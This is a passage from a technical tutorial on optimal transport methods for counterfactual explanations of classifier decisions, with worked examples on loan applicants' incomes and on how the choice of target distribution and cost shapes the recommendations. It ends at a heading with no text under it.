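# Optimal transport for counterfactual explanation: moving a population of inputs to a desired outcome

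## Counterfactual explanations and optimal transport: the background

A counterfactual explanation is a changed input, close to the original, for which a model gives a different, desired output. Optimal transport is the branch of mathematics that studies how to move one distribution of mass onto another at the lowest total cost. It is useful when an explanation has to cover many inputs together, such as all the applicants a bank has refused or all the patients a classifier places in a high-risk group. The task is then to change the whole population so that the model gives the desired outputs, at the lowest total cost. Work combining the two subjects is recent, and Valero-Leal, Bischl and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Group Counterfactual Explanations*, still call the literature sparse.

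### One refused applicant

A bank refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 a year and tells them it would have approved the loan if they had earned £45,000. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) introduced counterfactual explanations with this example in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*. The bank's statement identifies a fact about the applicant on which the decision depends, without disclosing how its model works internally. Wachter and colleagues wrote with the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in mind, and they wanted such statements to help people understand a decision, contest it, or learn what to change before they apply again. Advice on what to change is now called recourse.

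To compute the explanation, one keeps the trained model $f$ fixed and searches over inputs. For a person with features $x$ and a desired output $y'$, Wachter and colleagues solve

$$\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x').$$

The squared term penalizes missing the desired output, and $d(x,x')$ is the distance between the person and the changed version. In practice they solve for $x'$ at one value of $\lambda$, raise $\lambda$, and solve again until the output is close enough to the target. Because the problem can have many local minima, they start each search from several random points and suggest offering the different minima as alternative explanations.

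The choice of distance $d$ matters more than the choice of optimiser. In one test, Wachter and colleagues used a small neural network that predicted law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance-exam score, and asked what would have to differ for the prediction to equal the average. With plain squared distance, the counterfactual for a student with a grade average of 2.7 had an average of 8.4, and the one for a student with 3.7 had −1.6. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even an absurd change in grade average added little to the distance. Wachter and colleagues then summed absolute changes instead, dividing each by the feature's median absolute deviation (a measure of its usual spread). Both grade averages then stayed the same, and only the exam scores changed, to 34.9 and 32.4.

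In the same test, the counterfactuals for the Black students changed their race to white, which is evidence that the prediction depends on race. An explanation that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that the prediction is independent of race, because it covers only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

### What goes wrong when everyone is treated alone

Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi (2024), in *Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport*, write the single-input problem in a form that makes its weakness at scale easy to see. Let $h(x)=+1$ mean approval and $h(x)=-1$ refusal, let $c(x,x')$ be the cost of changing $x$ into $x'$, and let $\mathcal{A}$ be the set of feasible changes. Then

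$$\mathrm{CE}(x)=\arg\min_{x'\in\mathcal{A}}\{\,c(x,x') : h(x')=+1\,\}.$$

If cost grows with distance, the answer sits on the decision boundary, because any point further inside the approved region would cost more than necessary. For a linear model that approves when $w\cdot x+b\ge 0$, with squared distance as the cost, the answer has a closed form:

$$x' = x-\frac{w\cdot x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w .$$

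The score at $x'$ is zero for every applicant. If income alone decides and the threshold is £45,000, applicants on £22,000, £30,000 and £38,000 all receive the same recommendation, so a group whose incomes spanned £16,000 is mapped to a single point. With more features, the mapping preserves differences between applicants along the boundary but removes differences across it, so all the recommended points lie on a hyperplane.

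Few real people may lie near the decision boundary. Ehyaei and colleagues give the example of support vector machines, which place the boundary to leave a wide margin between it and the nearest data, so the approved state that minimizes $c$ is an outlier. They also warn that a region may be empty because of a social barrier or an unrecorded cost, which would make the recommended state harder to reach than $c$ suggests. People directed to the same state may also compete for it, as when every buyer is sent to the one nearest affordable house.

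The statement to the single applicant is still true, because an income of £45,000 would have changed that decision. The problem arises when someone reads thousands of such statements together as a description of what the refused population should become.

### Moving a whole population: maps and plans

We represent a population as a probability distribution over inputs. A list of $n$ people becomes a distribution that puts mass $1/n$ on each of $n$ points, while a very large population may have a smooth density instead. We write $P$ for the factual distribution, which is the population as observed, and $Q$ for the target distribution, which we treat as fixed for now. Moving one unit of mass from $x$ to $y$ has a ground cost $c(x,y)$, often the squared distance between them.

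Gaspard Monge posed the original problem in 1781, with the moving of soil for fortifications in mind. He looked for a transport map $T$, a function that sends each source point to exactly one destination:

$$\min_{T}\int c\bigl(x,T(x)\bigr)\,dP(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad T_{\#}P=Q .$$

The constraint $T_{\#}P=Q$ means that for every region $B$, the share of the population that $T$ sends into $B$ equals $Q(B)$. The integral is the average cost per person.

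In 1942 Leonid Kantorovich relaxed the problem by allowing mass at one point to go to several places. His unknown is a transport plan, or coupling: a joint distribution $\pi$ in which $\pi(A\times B)$ is the amount of mass that travels from region $A$ to region $B$. Writing $\mathcal{X}$ for the whole input space, the problem is

$$\min_{\pi}\int c(x,y)\,d\pi(x,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \pi(A\times\mathcal{X})=P(A),\qquad \pi(\mathcal{X}\times B)=Q(B).$$

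The two marginal constraints require that all the mass starting in $A$ be assigned a destination, possibly in $A$ itself, and that each region $B$ receive exactly its quota. For finite lists, the plan is a table of nonnegative numbers with prescribed row and column sums. The total cost is linear in the entries, so the problem is a linear program. A map is the special case in which each row has only one nonzero entry. A map gives a refused applicant one recommendation, while a general plan can give several, each with a share attached.

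An optimal plan exists under mild conditions. At least one admissible plan always exists, because spreading the mass of every source point over all destinations in proportion to $Q$ satisfies both constraints, though rarely at low cost. Peyré (2025) proves in *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* that, on any of the usual spaces, some plan attains the minimum whenever the cost is nonnegative and lower semicontinuous. Every continuous cost is lower semicontinuous.

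An optimal map can fail to exist in two ways. There may be no admissible map. For example, if the whole source sits at one point and $Q$ puts half its mass on each of two points, no function can send the source to $Q$. Or there may be admissible maps but no best one. In Peyré's example, the source is spread evenly along a vertical segment of length one, and $Q$ puts half its mass on a copy of the segment one unit to the left and half on a copy one unit to the right. A plan can split the mass at every point and send the halves straight across, which gives the minimum squared cost of 1. A map has to send each point either left or right, so it cannot fill both copies without some vertical movement. It can cut the source into short pieces and stretch one half of each piece over the piece's full height on the left, and the other half over the same height on the right. The cost approaches 1 as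 the pieces get shorter, but no map attains it.

Yann Brenier found the conditions under which these difficulties vanish. Suppose that the cost is squared Euclidean distance, that $P$ has a density, and that both distributions have finite second moments. Then there is a convex function $\varphi$ such that

$$T=\nabla\varphi$$

is an optimal map. It is unique except on a set to which $P$ gives no mass, and the optimal plan does not split anything. On the line, the derivative of a convex function is an increasing function, so Brenier's map never lets two people change places. In several dimensions the corresponding property is $(T(x)-T(x'))\cdot(x-x')\ge 0$: the displacement between two people may shrink or turn, but not by more than a right angle. Being a gradient is a stronger demand than this inequality. A rotation of the plane by ten degrees satisfies the inequality, and it is still not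 an optimal map, because it is not the gradient of anything.

Real datasets are finite lists of points and have no density, so Brenier's theorem does not apply to them directly. If the two lists have the same length and all points have equal weight, at least one optimal plan is still a one-to-one matching. If the lengths or weights differ, a plan may have to split a point's mass among several targets.

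### The Wasserstein distance, worked by hand

When the ground cost is a power $p\ge 1$ of a distance $d$, the least total cost yields a distance between populations:

$$W_p(P,Q)=\Bigl(\min_{\pi}\int d(x,y)^p\,d\pi(x,y)\Bigr)^{1/p},$$

where $\pi$ runs over the plans from $P$ to $Q$. This is the Wasserstein distance. $W_1$ is the average distance that mass travels under the best arrangement, and $W_2$ is the root-mean-square distance. For distributions with finite $p$-th moments it behaves as a distance should: it is symmetric, it is zero only when the two populations coincide, and a detour through a third population never shortens the way.

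In one example, three people are at positions 1, 2 and 4 on a line, and three destinations are at 5, 6 and 9. The weights are equal, and the cost is squared distance. There are six possible matchings.

| Destinations of 1, 2 and 4 | Squared moves | Sum | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 6, 9 | 16 + 16 + 25 | 57 | 19 |
| 6, 5, 9 | 25 + 9 + 25 | 59 | 19.67 |
| 5, 9, 6 | 16 + 49 + 4 | 69 | 23 |
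| 6, 9, 5 | 25 + 49 + 1 | 75 | 25 |
| 9, 5, 6 | 64 + 9 + 4 | 77 | 25.67 |
| 9, 6, 5 | 64 + 16 + 1 | 81 | 27 |

Matching in order gives the smallest mean squared distance, 57/3 = 19, and the reversed matching gives the largest, 81/3 = 27. Splitting a point's mass among several targets cannot lower the minimum, because every plan between these two lists is a weighted average of the six matchings. So $W_2=\sqrt{19}\approx 4.36$.

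The order wins for a reason that has nothing to do with these particular numbers. Take two people at $x<x'$ and two destinations at $y<y'$. Crossing them instead of keeping them in order changes the total squared cost by

$$(x-y')^2+(x'-y)^2-(x-y)^2-(x'-y')^2=2(x'-x)(y'-y)>0 .$$

For the people at 1 and 4 and the destinations 5 and 9, the difference is 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, which is the gap between 57 and 81. Undoing a crossing therefore improves any matching that contains one, and only the sorted matching has no crossings.

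Squared cost makes the optimal matching unique here. With plain distance as the cost, all six matchings tie at 13/3, because every destination lies to the right of every source and the total movement is always 13. Peyré shows that any strictly convex function of the displacement gives a unique optimal matching for distinct points on the line.

Sorting pairs the lowest third of one population with the lowest third of the other, the middle third with the middle third, and so on up. Put in terms of ranks, the rule no longer depends on the lists having equal length. Let $F_P^{-1}(r)$ be the quantile function of $P$, the smallest value at or below which at least a fraction $r$ of the population lies. In the example $F_P^{-1}$ is 1 on the first third of the ranks, 2 on the next and 4 on the last, while $F_Q^{-1}$ is 5, 6 and 9. The average over ranks of the squared gap is (16 + 16 + 25)/3 = 19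 again. For any two distributions on the line with finite $p$-th moments,

$$W_p(P,Q)^p=\int_0^1\bigl|F_P^{-1}(r)-F_Q^{-1}(r)\bigr|^p\,dr .$$

The formula also covers cases in which no map exists. Remove the person at 2, so that the people at 1 and 4 carry mass 1/2 each, and keep the three destinations at mass 1/3. The lower half of the ranks belongs to position 1 and fills all of destination 5 and half of destination 6:

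| | to 5 | to 6 | to 9 | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| from 1 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 0 | 1/2 |
| from 4 | 0 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| Column sum | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |

The cost of this plan is 16/3 + 25/6 + 4/6 + 25/3 = 18.5, and both people have to split.

For squared cost, we can also separate a common shift exactly from a change of shape. Peyré proves that $W_2^2$ equals the squared distance between the two means plus the $W_2^2$ that remains after centring both populations at zero. In the three-person example, the means are 7/3 and 20/3. Moving everyone up by the difference, about 4.33, accounts for 169/9, or about 18.78, of the total of 19, so this shift is almost the whole explanation. The change of shape accounts for the remaining 0.22.

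Inputs with several features have no natural order, so they can't be sorted as single values can. The sliced Wasserstein distance is based on projecting both populations onto many directions, applying the quantile formula in each, and averaging the results.

### Group and global methods before transport

Other methods tried to explain more than one input, or to give more than one explanation, before transport did. DiCE (Mothilal et al., 2020) offers each person several different counterfactuals. AReS, introduced in *Beyond Individualized Recourse* (Rawal and Lakkaraju, 2020), summarises recourse for a population as a short list of if-then rules, grouped by subpopulation. *GLOBE-CE* (Ley, Mishra and Magazzeni, 2023) gives a whole group one direction of change $\delta$ and moves each member along it only as far as necessary, so that $x'=x+k\delta$ with the smallest $k$ that works. This is easy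 to read and moves inputs less than a single rigid shift, but stopping at the smallest $k$ again leaves everybody at the boundary.

Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Romero Morales (2024), in *Mathematical optimization modelling for group counterfactual explanations*, optimise the counterfactuals of a group together. In the one-to-one version, they minimise $\sum_i\lVert x_i-x_i'\rVert^2$ while requiring every $x_i'$ to score above a threshold. Valero-Leal and colleagues observe that for a linear classifier this problem separates into $n$ single-person problems. Carrizosa and colleagues therefore suggest an extra constraint, $\lVert x_i'-x_j'\rVert\le K\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert$, so that similar people receive similar counterfactuals. This constraint limits the distance between two people's counterfactuals but still allows everyone to receive the same one. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the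 Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) attributes a different line of work to Lodi and Ramírez-Ayerbe, in which the aim is to find a small set of shared actions that serves many individuals.

These methods control the rules, direction or spacing of the changes, but not how much of the population should arrive in each region. Kantorovich's second constraint, $\pi(\mathcal{X}\times B)=Q(B)$, sets that amount, but someone has to supply $Q$.

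## Choosing the target and the cost

An analyst can specify the target distribution $Q$ directly, or leave it free and constrain the label each person receives, the distribution of the model's outputs, or the form of the map. This choice determines most of what the explanation will recommend, and the ground cost determines the rest, before anyone picks an algorithm.

### Four problems on one set of incomes

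Suppose a model scores applicants by dividing their income, in tens of thousands of pounds, by 10, and approves anyone with an income of 5 or more. The three refused applicants have incomes of 1, 2 and 3, and the accepted applicants have incomes of 5, 7 and 9. The cost is squared distance. We write $\mathcal{X}^+$ for the inputs that the model approves and $\Pi(P,Q)$ for the set of plans from $P$ to $Q$.

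In the label problem, every moved input must get the desired label, and the destinations are otherwise free:

$$\min_{Q}\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\int c\,d\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad Q(\mathcal{X}^+)=1 .$$

In the input-matching problem, the moved inputs must reproduce a given input distribution $Q$, such as the accepted population. This is Kantorovich's problem unchanged, and it is the basis of collective counterfactuals:

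$$\min_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\int c\,d\pi\quad\text{with } Q \text{ given}.$$

In the output-matching problem, the target is a distribution $R$ of model outputs, and the inputs should stay as near as possible to the factual ones:

$$\min_{Q}\ \min_{\pi\in\Pi(P,Q)}\int c\,d\pi\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_{\#}Q=R .$$

In *Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport*, Cao, Nilsson and colleagues (2025) pose a version of the problem that limits the input and output distances instead of requiring an exact match.

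In the single-map problem, the label condition returns, but one simple map from a family $\mathcal{T}$ must serve the whole group. The family might contain only common shifts, or all affine functions:

$$\min_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\int c\bigl(x,T(x)\bigr)\,dP(x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(T(x))=+1\ \text{ for every } x \text{ in the group}.$$

For the output target, take scores of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, and for the single map, take a common shift.

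| Problem | Where 1, 2 and 3 go | Squared moves | Mean cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 5, 5, 5 | 16 + 9 + 4 | 29/3 ≈ 9.67 |
| Input matching | 5, 7, 9 | 16 + 25 + 36 | 77/3 ≈ 25.67 |
| Output matching | 5, 6, 7 | 16 + 16 + 16 | 16 |
| Single map (shift by 4) | 5, 6, 7 | 16 + 16 + 16 | 16 |

The model, the applicants and the cost are the same in every row, yet the applicant who earns 3 is told to earn 5, 9 or 7, depending on the row. Each total is the cost of shifting the mean plus the cost of changing the group's shape. The label problem raises the mean by 3, which costs 9, and input matching raises it by 5, which costs 25. The change of shape adds 2/3 in both cases, because the label problem moves the whole group to a single point and input matching doubles its spread.

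Output matching and the common shift agree here only because the target scores are spaced like the incomes. With target scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, output matching would send the applicants to 5, 5 and 8, while the common shift would still be 4. This example has a single feature, so each score belongs to exactly one income. With several features, many inputs share a score, so output matching can choose among them, and it sends each applicant to the nearest input with their assigned score. For a linear score $w\cdot x+b$, the squared distance from $x$ to the nearest input with score $s$ is $(s-w\cdot x-b)^2/\lVert w\rVert^2$. The best assignment therefore matches applicants to target scores in order of their present scores, lowest to lowest and highest to highest, and everyone moves along $w$.

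### Why free destinations separate

The label problem looks like a transport problem, but it falls apart into one small problem per person. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, state and prove this for a related task, in which they move a distribution over the hidden background causes of an observation onto the set of causes that would have produced a different outcome. The argument carries over directly. Let

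$$m(x)=\min_{y\in\mathcal{X}^+}c(x,y)$$

be the cost of the cheapest approved input for a person at $x$. Take any plan $\pi$ whose destinations all lie in $\mathcal{X}^+$. No pair $(x,y)$ in the plan can cost less than $m(x)$, so

$$\int c(x,y)\,d\pi(x,y)\ \ge\ \int m(x)\,d\pi(x,y)=\int m(x)\,dP(x).$$

The right-hand side does not depend on the plan. The map that sends each person to their lowest-cost approved input attains this value, so it is optimal. If the lowest-cost input is unique for almost everyone, it is the only optimal plan.

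The proof requires a minimum to exist, and for squared distance this holds if $\mathcal{X}^+$ is nonempty and closed. If a rule approves only incomes strictly above 5, a rejected applicant has no nearest approved income, because 5.01 is closer than 5.1, 5.001 is closer still, and so on. In practice one requires a score at or above a threshold, often with a margin.

The result applies to some formulations that look collective. Valero-Leal and colleagues define a probabilistic group counterfactual as the minimum-cost plan over all possible destination distributions, subject only to the label condition. As written, this is the label problem. Its solution is the set of individual counterfactuals, so each person receives the same recommendation as when counterfactuals are computed separately.

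The inequality holds for every plan that moves the population into the approved region, so 29/3 is a lower bound on the average cost in all four rows of the table. The average cost is 16 above this bound for reproducing the accepted population and 19/3 above it for giving everyone the same raise.

### What ties one applicant to another

One test for coupling is to add a person to the group and see whether anyone else's recommendation changes. Suppose a fourth applicant arrives with an income of 0 and the targets stay the same. In the label problem, the applicant with an income of 1 still goes to 5. In input matching, the newcomer takes three quarters of the places at 5, so the applicant at 1 now has a one-third share at 5 and a two-thirds share at 7. In output matching, that applicant has a one-third share at 5 and a two-thirds share at 6. Under a common shift, the newcomer needs a raise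 of 5, so everyone gets the same raise and the applicant at 1 goes to 6.

A fixed marginal is therefore one way to couple people, and a restricted map is another. A penalty on the marginal also does it. Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi (2025), in *Collective Counterfactual Explanations*, add to the cost of moving people a multiple $\lambda$ of the chi-squared deviation

$$\sum_y \frac{\bigl(q(y)-p^+(y)\bigr)^2}{p^+(y)},$$

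where $q$ gives the shares of the moved population and $p^+$ those of the accepted one. Let each of the original three applicants have one destination. Only 5, 7 and 9 are possible, because the deviation is infinite if anyone lands where no accepted applicant is. When $\lambda$ is below 3, crowding is cheap and all three go to 5. Between 3 and 18, the applicant on 3 moves on to 7, the cheapest way to relieve the crowding. Above 18, the result is 5, 7 and 9. A single number thus leads from the label problem to input matching.

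Constraints on spacing can move the answer from the label problem's solution towards the common shift. Carrizosa and colleagues' upper bound on spacing permits 5, 5 and 5, so Valero-Leal and colleagues add a lower bound, $\lVert x_i'-x_j'\rVert\ge\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert/k$. With $k=2$, the applicants must keep at least half their original spacing, and the lowest-cost answer is 5, 5.5 and 6, at a mean cost of about 12.4. With $k=1$, the lowest-cost answer is 5, 6 and 7.

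Any other condition on the moved population as a whole has a similar effect, and the increase in transport cost is hard to predict. Liu and colleagues also study a version in which the moved background causes must be statistically independent of one another, which the nearest-point map no longer solves. In one of their synthetic models, with five variables, this requirement raised the transport cost only from 0.24 to 0.25. In another, with six variables, the transport cost was 0.29 for the nearest-point solution and 0.71 for the lowest-cost exactly independent solution their solvers found.

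A small set of actions is a compromise between one map for everybody and one recommendation per person. *GLANCE* (2024) treats the choice as a three-way trade-off among the share of people who obtain the desired outcome, the cost of the actions and the number of actions. In the income example, a single raise that works for everyone has a cost of 48/3. With two raises, the best pair is 4 for the lowest earner and 3 for the other two, at a cost of 34/3. With three raises, we have the label problem again, and the cost is 29/3. A single raise of 3 would reduce the cost to 9, but it would leave the lowest earner with an income of 4 and cut validity to two thirds.

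### What the cost has to measure

The ground cost is supposed to represent the effort and resources that a change takes in the real world. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (2026) calls it "highly domain and use-case-specific", and even with a default formula, someone still has to decide what a change costs. The target determines how precise that decision must be.

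In the label problem, each applicant's options compete only with that applicant's other options, so squaring the distance or multiplying all of one person's costs by ten doesn't change the recommendations. Input matching trades one person's effort against another's, so the size of each person's costs matters. For example, two applicants at 1 and 3 might be matched to places at 5 and 9. With equal unit costs, the best plan under squared distance is the sorted one, which sends 1 to 5 and 3 to 9. If each unit of squared change is more than 1.5 times as burdensome for the applicant at 3 as for the applicant at 1, the crossed plan has the lower total cost, and the poorer applicant has to reach 9. An analyst who fixes a marginal is therefore judging how different people's burdens compare, even if the code contains only a squared distance.

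Benefits at the destination have the opposite effect. Ehyaei and colleagues note that some changes, such as building up savings, benefit a person whether or not they get the loan, and they subtract this benefit from the cost. Suppose each unit of income is worth 6. The label problem then minimises $(y-x)^2-6y$ over $y\ge 5$, and its answer changes from 5, 5, 5 to 5, 5, 6. Input matching still gives 5, 7 and 9, because every plan that fills the same places has the same total benefit.

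The choice of exponent on distance is also a judgement. In Peyré's book-shifting example, people at 1, 2, 3 and 4 must fill places at 3, 4, 5 and 6. Everyone can move up by 2, or the people at 3 and 4 can stay put while those at 1 and 2 jump by 4. With plain distance, both arrangements cost 2 on average. With squared distance, the common shift costs 4 and the jumps cost 8. With the square root of distance, the shift costs about 1.41 and the jumps cost 1. Squared cost therefore spreads a change over many people, while a concave cost such as the square root concentrates it on a few. Whether concentrating it is acceptable depends on the change. If the change is moving house, it may well be better for two people to move than four.

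### Units and weights

With several numerical features, the usual ground cost is a weighted sum of squares:

$$c(x,y)=\sum_j\lambda_j\,(x_j-y_j)^2 .$$

Dividing each feature by its standard deviation $s_j$ is equivalent to setting $\lambda_j=1/s_j^2$. This stops the choice of units from affecting the result, as it did when Wachter and colleagues obtained a grade average of 8.4. But it also assumes that changing income by one standard deviation is as hard as changing debt by one standard deviation, and nothing in the data supports that assumption.

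The rate depends on which population is used to compute the standard deviation. For the refused incomes 1, 2 and 3, the weight is 1.5. For the refused and accepted incomes together, it is about 0.13, roughly a twelfth as large, because the gap between the two groups counts as part of the spread. Features on which the groups hardly differ keep roughly the same weight. Standardising on the pooled data therefore lowers the transport cost of changing specifically the features that separate the refused from the accepted.

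In the label problem with a linear score, the weights enter the recommendation directly. The cheapest way to reach the boundary changes feature $j$ by an amount proportional to

$$\frac{w_j}{\lambda_j},$$

where $w_j$ is the model's coefficient. The model supplies the numerator and the analyst supplies the denominator. A report that income should change twice as much as savings may reflect the classifier, the cost, or both, and the recommended change alone cannot settle which.

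When a marginal is fixed, rescaling a feature can also change which target each input moves to. Suppose two applicants must be matched one-to-one with two accepted profiles, with income measured in tens of thousands of pounds and savings in thousands.

| | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | 2 | 3 |
| Applicant B | 3 | 1 |
| Profile C | 5 | 4 |
| Profile D | 7 | 7 |

In these units, sending A to C and B to D costs 10 + 52 = 62, and sending A to D and B to C costs 41 + 13 = 54, so the second plan has the lower cost. If we record income in thousands of pounds, the same unit as savings, every squared income gap grows a hundredfold. The totals become 2,537 for the first plan and 2,925 for the second, so the first plan now has the lower cost, although nobody's circumstances have changed. If $\lambda$ is the weight on income in the original units and savings keep a weight of 1, the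 second plan's cost minus the first's is $4\lambda-12$, so the first plan has the lower cost when $\lambda$ exceeds 3.

The two plans correspond to two rankings. A has the lower income, so ranking by income pairs A with C, and B has the lower savings, so ranking by savings pairs B with C. When the rankings conflict, the weight determines which one the optimal plan follows. *From Knothe's transport to Brenier's map and a continuation method* (Carlier, Galichon and Santambrogio, 2008) shows that as one weight comes to dominate, the optimal plan approaches the Knothe–Rosenblatt map. This map matches people by rank on the feature with the largest weight, then by rank on the next feature among people who share a value of the first, and so on.

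They give an explicit case with two features, in which the source is a standard Gaussian and the target is a Gaussian with covariance entries $a$, $b$, $c$. For $a=c=2$ and $b=1$, their formula gives these maps at equal weights and in the limit where the second feature dominates:

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.37&0.37\\0.37&1.37\end{pmatrix}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\begin{pmatrix}1.22&0.71\\0&1.41\end{pmatrix}.$$

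With equal weights, a person who starts one unit higher on the first feature gets a recommendation 0.37 higher on the second. This dependence disappears in the limit, even though both maps carry the same source to the same target. The 0.37 therefore reflects the analyst's choice of weights rather than a property of the model or the population.

The optimal plan may not converge to the feature-by-feature map when many targets tie on the dominant feature. In a counterexample by Carlier and colleagues, every target has the same value of that feature, so it cannot be used to rank them. The optimal plan is the same for all positive weights, and it differs from the feature-by-feature map. Ties are common in real features such as the number of dependants.

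### Features that cannot change, and features without a scale

One can set the cost of changing a feature to infinity if nobody can change it. Ehyaei and colleagues use a version of the existence theorem for optimal plans that allows infinite costs. Features that can change in only one direction, such as age, are handled similarly. The cost is infinite if the recommended age is lower than the present one.

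In the label problem, changing a fixed attribute can be given infinite cost as long as the model approves some input with the person's value of that attribute. This can fail in input matching. Suppose women make up two thirds of the refused applicants and one third of the accepted ones. Matching the two groups then requires at least a third of the mass to change sex. A high but finite cost, which Ehyaei and colleagues suggest for gender, yields a plan containing these impossible recommendations, and an infinite cost gives every plan infinite cost. Matching refused women to accepted women and refused men to accepted men solves the problem by changing the target.

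Freezing a feature such as sex or race makes sense when counterfactuals are meant as advice, since advice to change it is useless. But it also prevents them from showing whether the model depends on that feature. By letting counterfactuals change race, Wachter and colleagues found that their grade predictor depended on it.

Some requirements concern averages over the whole plan, so no cost on single pairs can express them. For these, Ehyaei and colleagues use linear constraints of the form $\int w(x,y)\,d\pi(x,y)=0$. With a suitable $w$, the constraint can require the average burden on women to equal that on men. A solution exists whenever at least one plan satisfies the constraints.

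The cost can also encourage recommendations that change few features. Suppose a linear score with coefficients 2 and 1 must rise by 10. Minimizing the squared cost changes the two features by 4 and 2, whereas minimizing the sum of absolute changes alters only the first, by 5. People usually find the second recommendation easier to follow, and Ehyaei and colleagues propose adding a term of this kind to the transport cost.

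Categories have no built-in distances, so someone has to assign them. The straightforward way is to make a table of the cost of changing each category to each other one, and add this cost to that of the numerical changes. The table doesn't have to be symmetric, since gaining a degree takes years and losing one is impossible. If it is asymmetric, the least total cost is no longer a distance between populations, but the same linear program still finds it.

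A common shortcut is to replace a category by a set of 0–1 columns and standardise them like everything else. A column whose category holds a share $p$ of the population has variance $p(1-p)$, so a move from category $a$ to category $b$ costs

$$\frac{1}{p_a(1-p_a)}+\frac{1}{p_b(1-p_b)} .$$

This is about 8 between two occupations with shares of 50% and 45%, and about 25 between the first and an occupation with a share of 5%. Moving to a rare category has a high transport cost because the category is rare, which may be unrelated to how hard it is to enter.

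### Which target for which question

The label problem suits a person who wants to know what would have changed the decision, and any group of people whose changes do not affect one another. An ordinary counterfactual method is enough in these cases, because transport adds nothing. Of the four problems, only this one finds the least change that each person needs. By contrast, the applicant who earns 3 and is told "earn 9" learns where the transport plan puts them, but could easily mistake 9 for the threshold.

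The input distribution has to be the target when places are limited or when a recommendation should lead to a state that real people occupy. For example, a common shift would keep house buyers from all heading for the same property, but it doesn't account for the number of houses. Setting the target marginal equal to the housing stock does.

An output target suits questions about totals and patterns. Cao and colleagues describe a retailer whose model predicts each customer's spending from discounts and product recommendations. The retailer wants to know what small change to its mix of discounts would make the model predict a different pattern of spending. No single customer has to cross a threshold, and the model need not be a classifier. If the desired output distribution includes low scores, some inputs will still have low scores.

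A single map is the right choice when the rule has to be public and the same for everyone. Valero-Leal and colleagues give the example of group litigation, where the plaintiffs need one criterion that a court can apply to every case. Uniformity also makes the result sensitive to extreme cases. Adding the newcomer with no income, for example, raised everyone's recommendation. Choosing who belongs to the group therefore deserves as much care as choosing the map.

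## Matching rejected inputs to the accepted population

Ehyaei and colleagues' collective counterfactual explanations move the refused population to states that accepted people already occupy. Their 2024 preprint fixes in advance where the refused population must arrive. Their 2025 NeurIPS version lets the arrivals differ from the accepted population but adds a penalty for the difference, which they justify with a model of people competing for resources. Both versions are meant to give advice that still works after many people have followed it. Ehyaei and colleagues compare ordinary counterfactuals to a navigation program that sends every driver down the road that would be fastest for a single driver.

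### A band just inside the approved region

Let $f$ be the model's score, positive for approval and negative for refusal. The source in the preprint is the refused part of the population, rescaled to a total mass of one. The target is the part of the population that lies in the band

$$L_\delta^+=\{x : 0<f(x)<r\},$$

also rescaled to one. The analyst chooses a share $\delta$, and $r$ is the level at which the band's share of the whole population passes $\delta$. A small $\delta$ keeps the required changes small but places everyone close to the boundary, where few real people may live. A larger $\delta$ spreads the arrivals out and costs more.

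In the earlier income example, the refused applicants earn 1, 2 and 3 and the accepted ones 5, 7 and 9. Suppose the band, including its boundary, contains a third of the six applicants, those at 5 and 7. The optimal plan sends 1 to 5 and 3 to 7, and splits the applicant at 2 evenly between them. The mean squared change in income is 49/3, compared with 77/3 for matching the whole accepted population and 29/3 for sending everyone to the nearest approved income.

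To advise one person, Ehyaei and colleagues draw a destination from $\pi(\cdot\mid x)$, that person's row of the plan divided by its sum. The applicant at 2 is assigned 5 or 7 with equal probability. Two applicants who both earn 2 have the same chances, but one may be told to earn 5 and the other 7. The preprint lists individual fairness among the method's advantages, citing a theorem that the optimal map between smooth densities is smooth, so that similar people receive similar advice. The theorem does not cover a finite list of people when the plan splits a person between destinations.

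The preprint also covers loans of different sizes, since a bank may refuse someone £20,000 but lend them £10,000. Each person is represented by their features and the loan amount they request, and approval gets stricter as the amount rises. The target is then the decision surface, weighted by how much of the population lies there. Only changes in the features count towards the transport cost, and a linear constraint prevents the plan from lowering the amount requested. Ehyaei and colleagues assume that, with a continuous range of amounts, enough people lie on the decision surface for it to serve as a target without a band around it.

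### One person's effort against the total

Suppose two refused people are at 0 and 1, and two accepted places are at 2 and 4. Each place takes one person, and the effort of a move is the squared distance.

| | to 2 | to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| from 0 | 4 | 16 |
| from 1 | 1 | 9 |

Sending 0 to 2 and 1 to 4 has a total transport cost of 13, while sending 0 to 4 and 1 to 2 has a total of 17. The optimal plan therefore requires an effort of 9 from the person at 1, although moving to 2 would require an effort of only 1.

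This extra effort is useful only if the bank limits how many people it accepts at 2, which the table does not show. If the bank lends to anyone who reaches 2, both people can go there for a total effort of 5. The collective plan then adds 8 units of effort, all from the person at 1, and nobody gains. If the bank accepts only one person at 2, the person at 1 is closer and probably gets there first, so the person at 0 has to reach 4, which takes 16 units of effort. The collective plan then reduces the total from 17 to 13 and the largest individual effort from 16 to 9. Ehyaei and colleagues describe the outcome of their method as more equitable and efficient, and the example supports that description when places are strictly limited.

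Most real cases fall between these two. Suppose both people can go to 2, but sharing it costs each of them $k$. The total cost of sharing is $5+2k$, so the collective plan is better overall when $k$ exceeds 4. For the person at 1, sharing costs $1+k$ and the collective plan costs 9, so that person prefers the collective plan only when $k$ exceeds 8. When $k$ is between 4 and 8, the collective plan lowers the total cost but makes the person at 1 worse off. The person at 0 gains $k$, which is more than the $8-k$ that the other loses, so a payment from the person at 0 to the person at 1 could leave both better off, but the transport plan doesn't include one.

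### Prices that would support the plan

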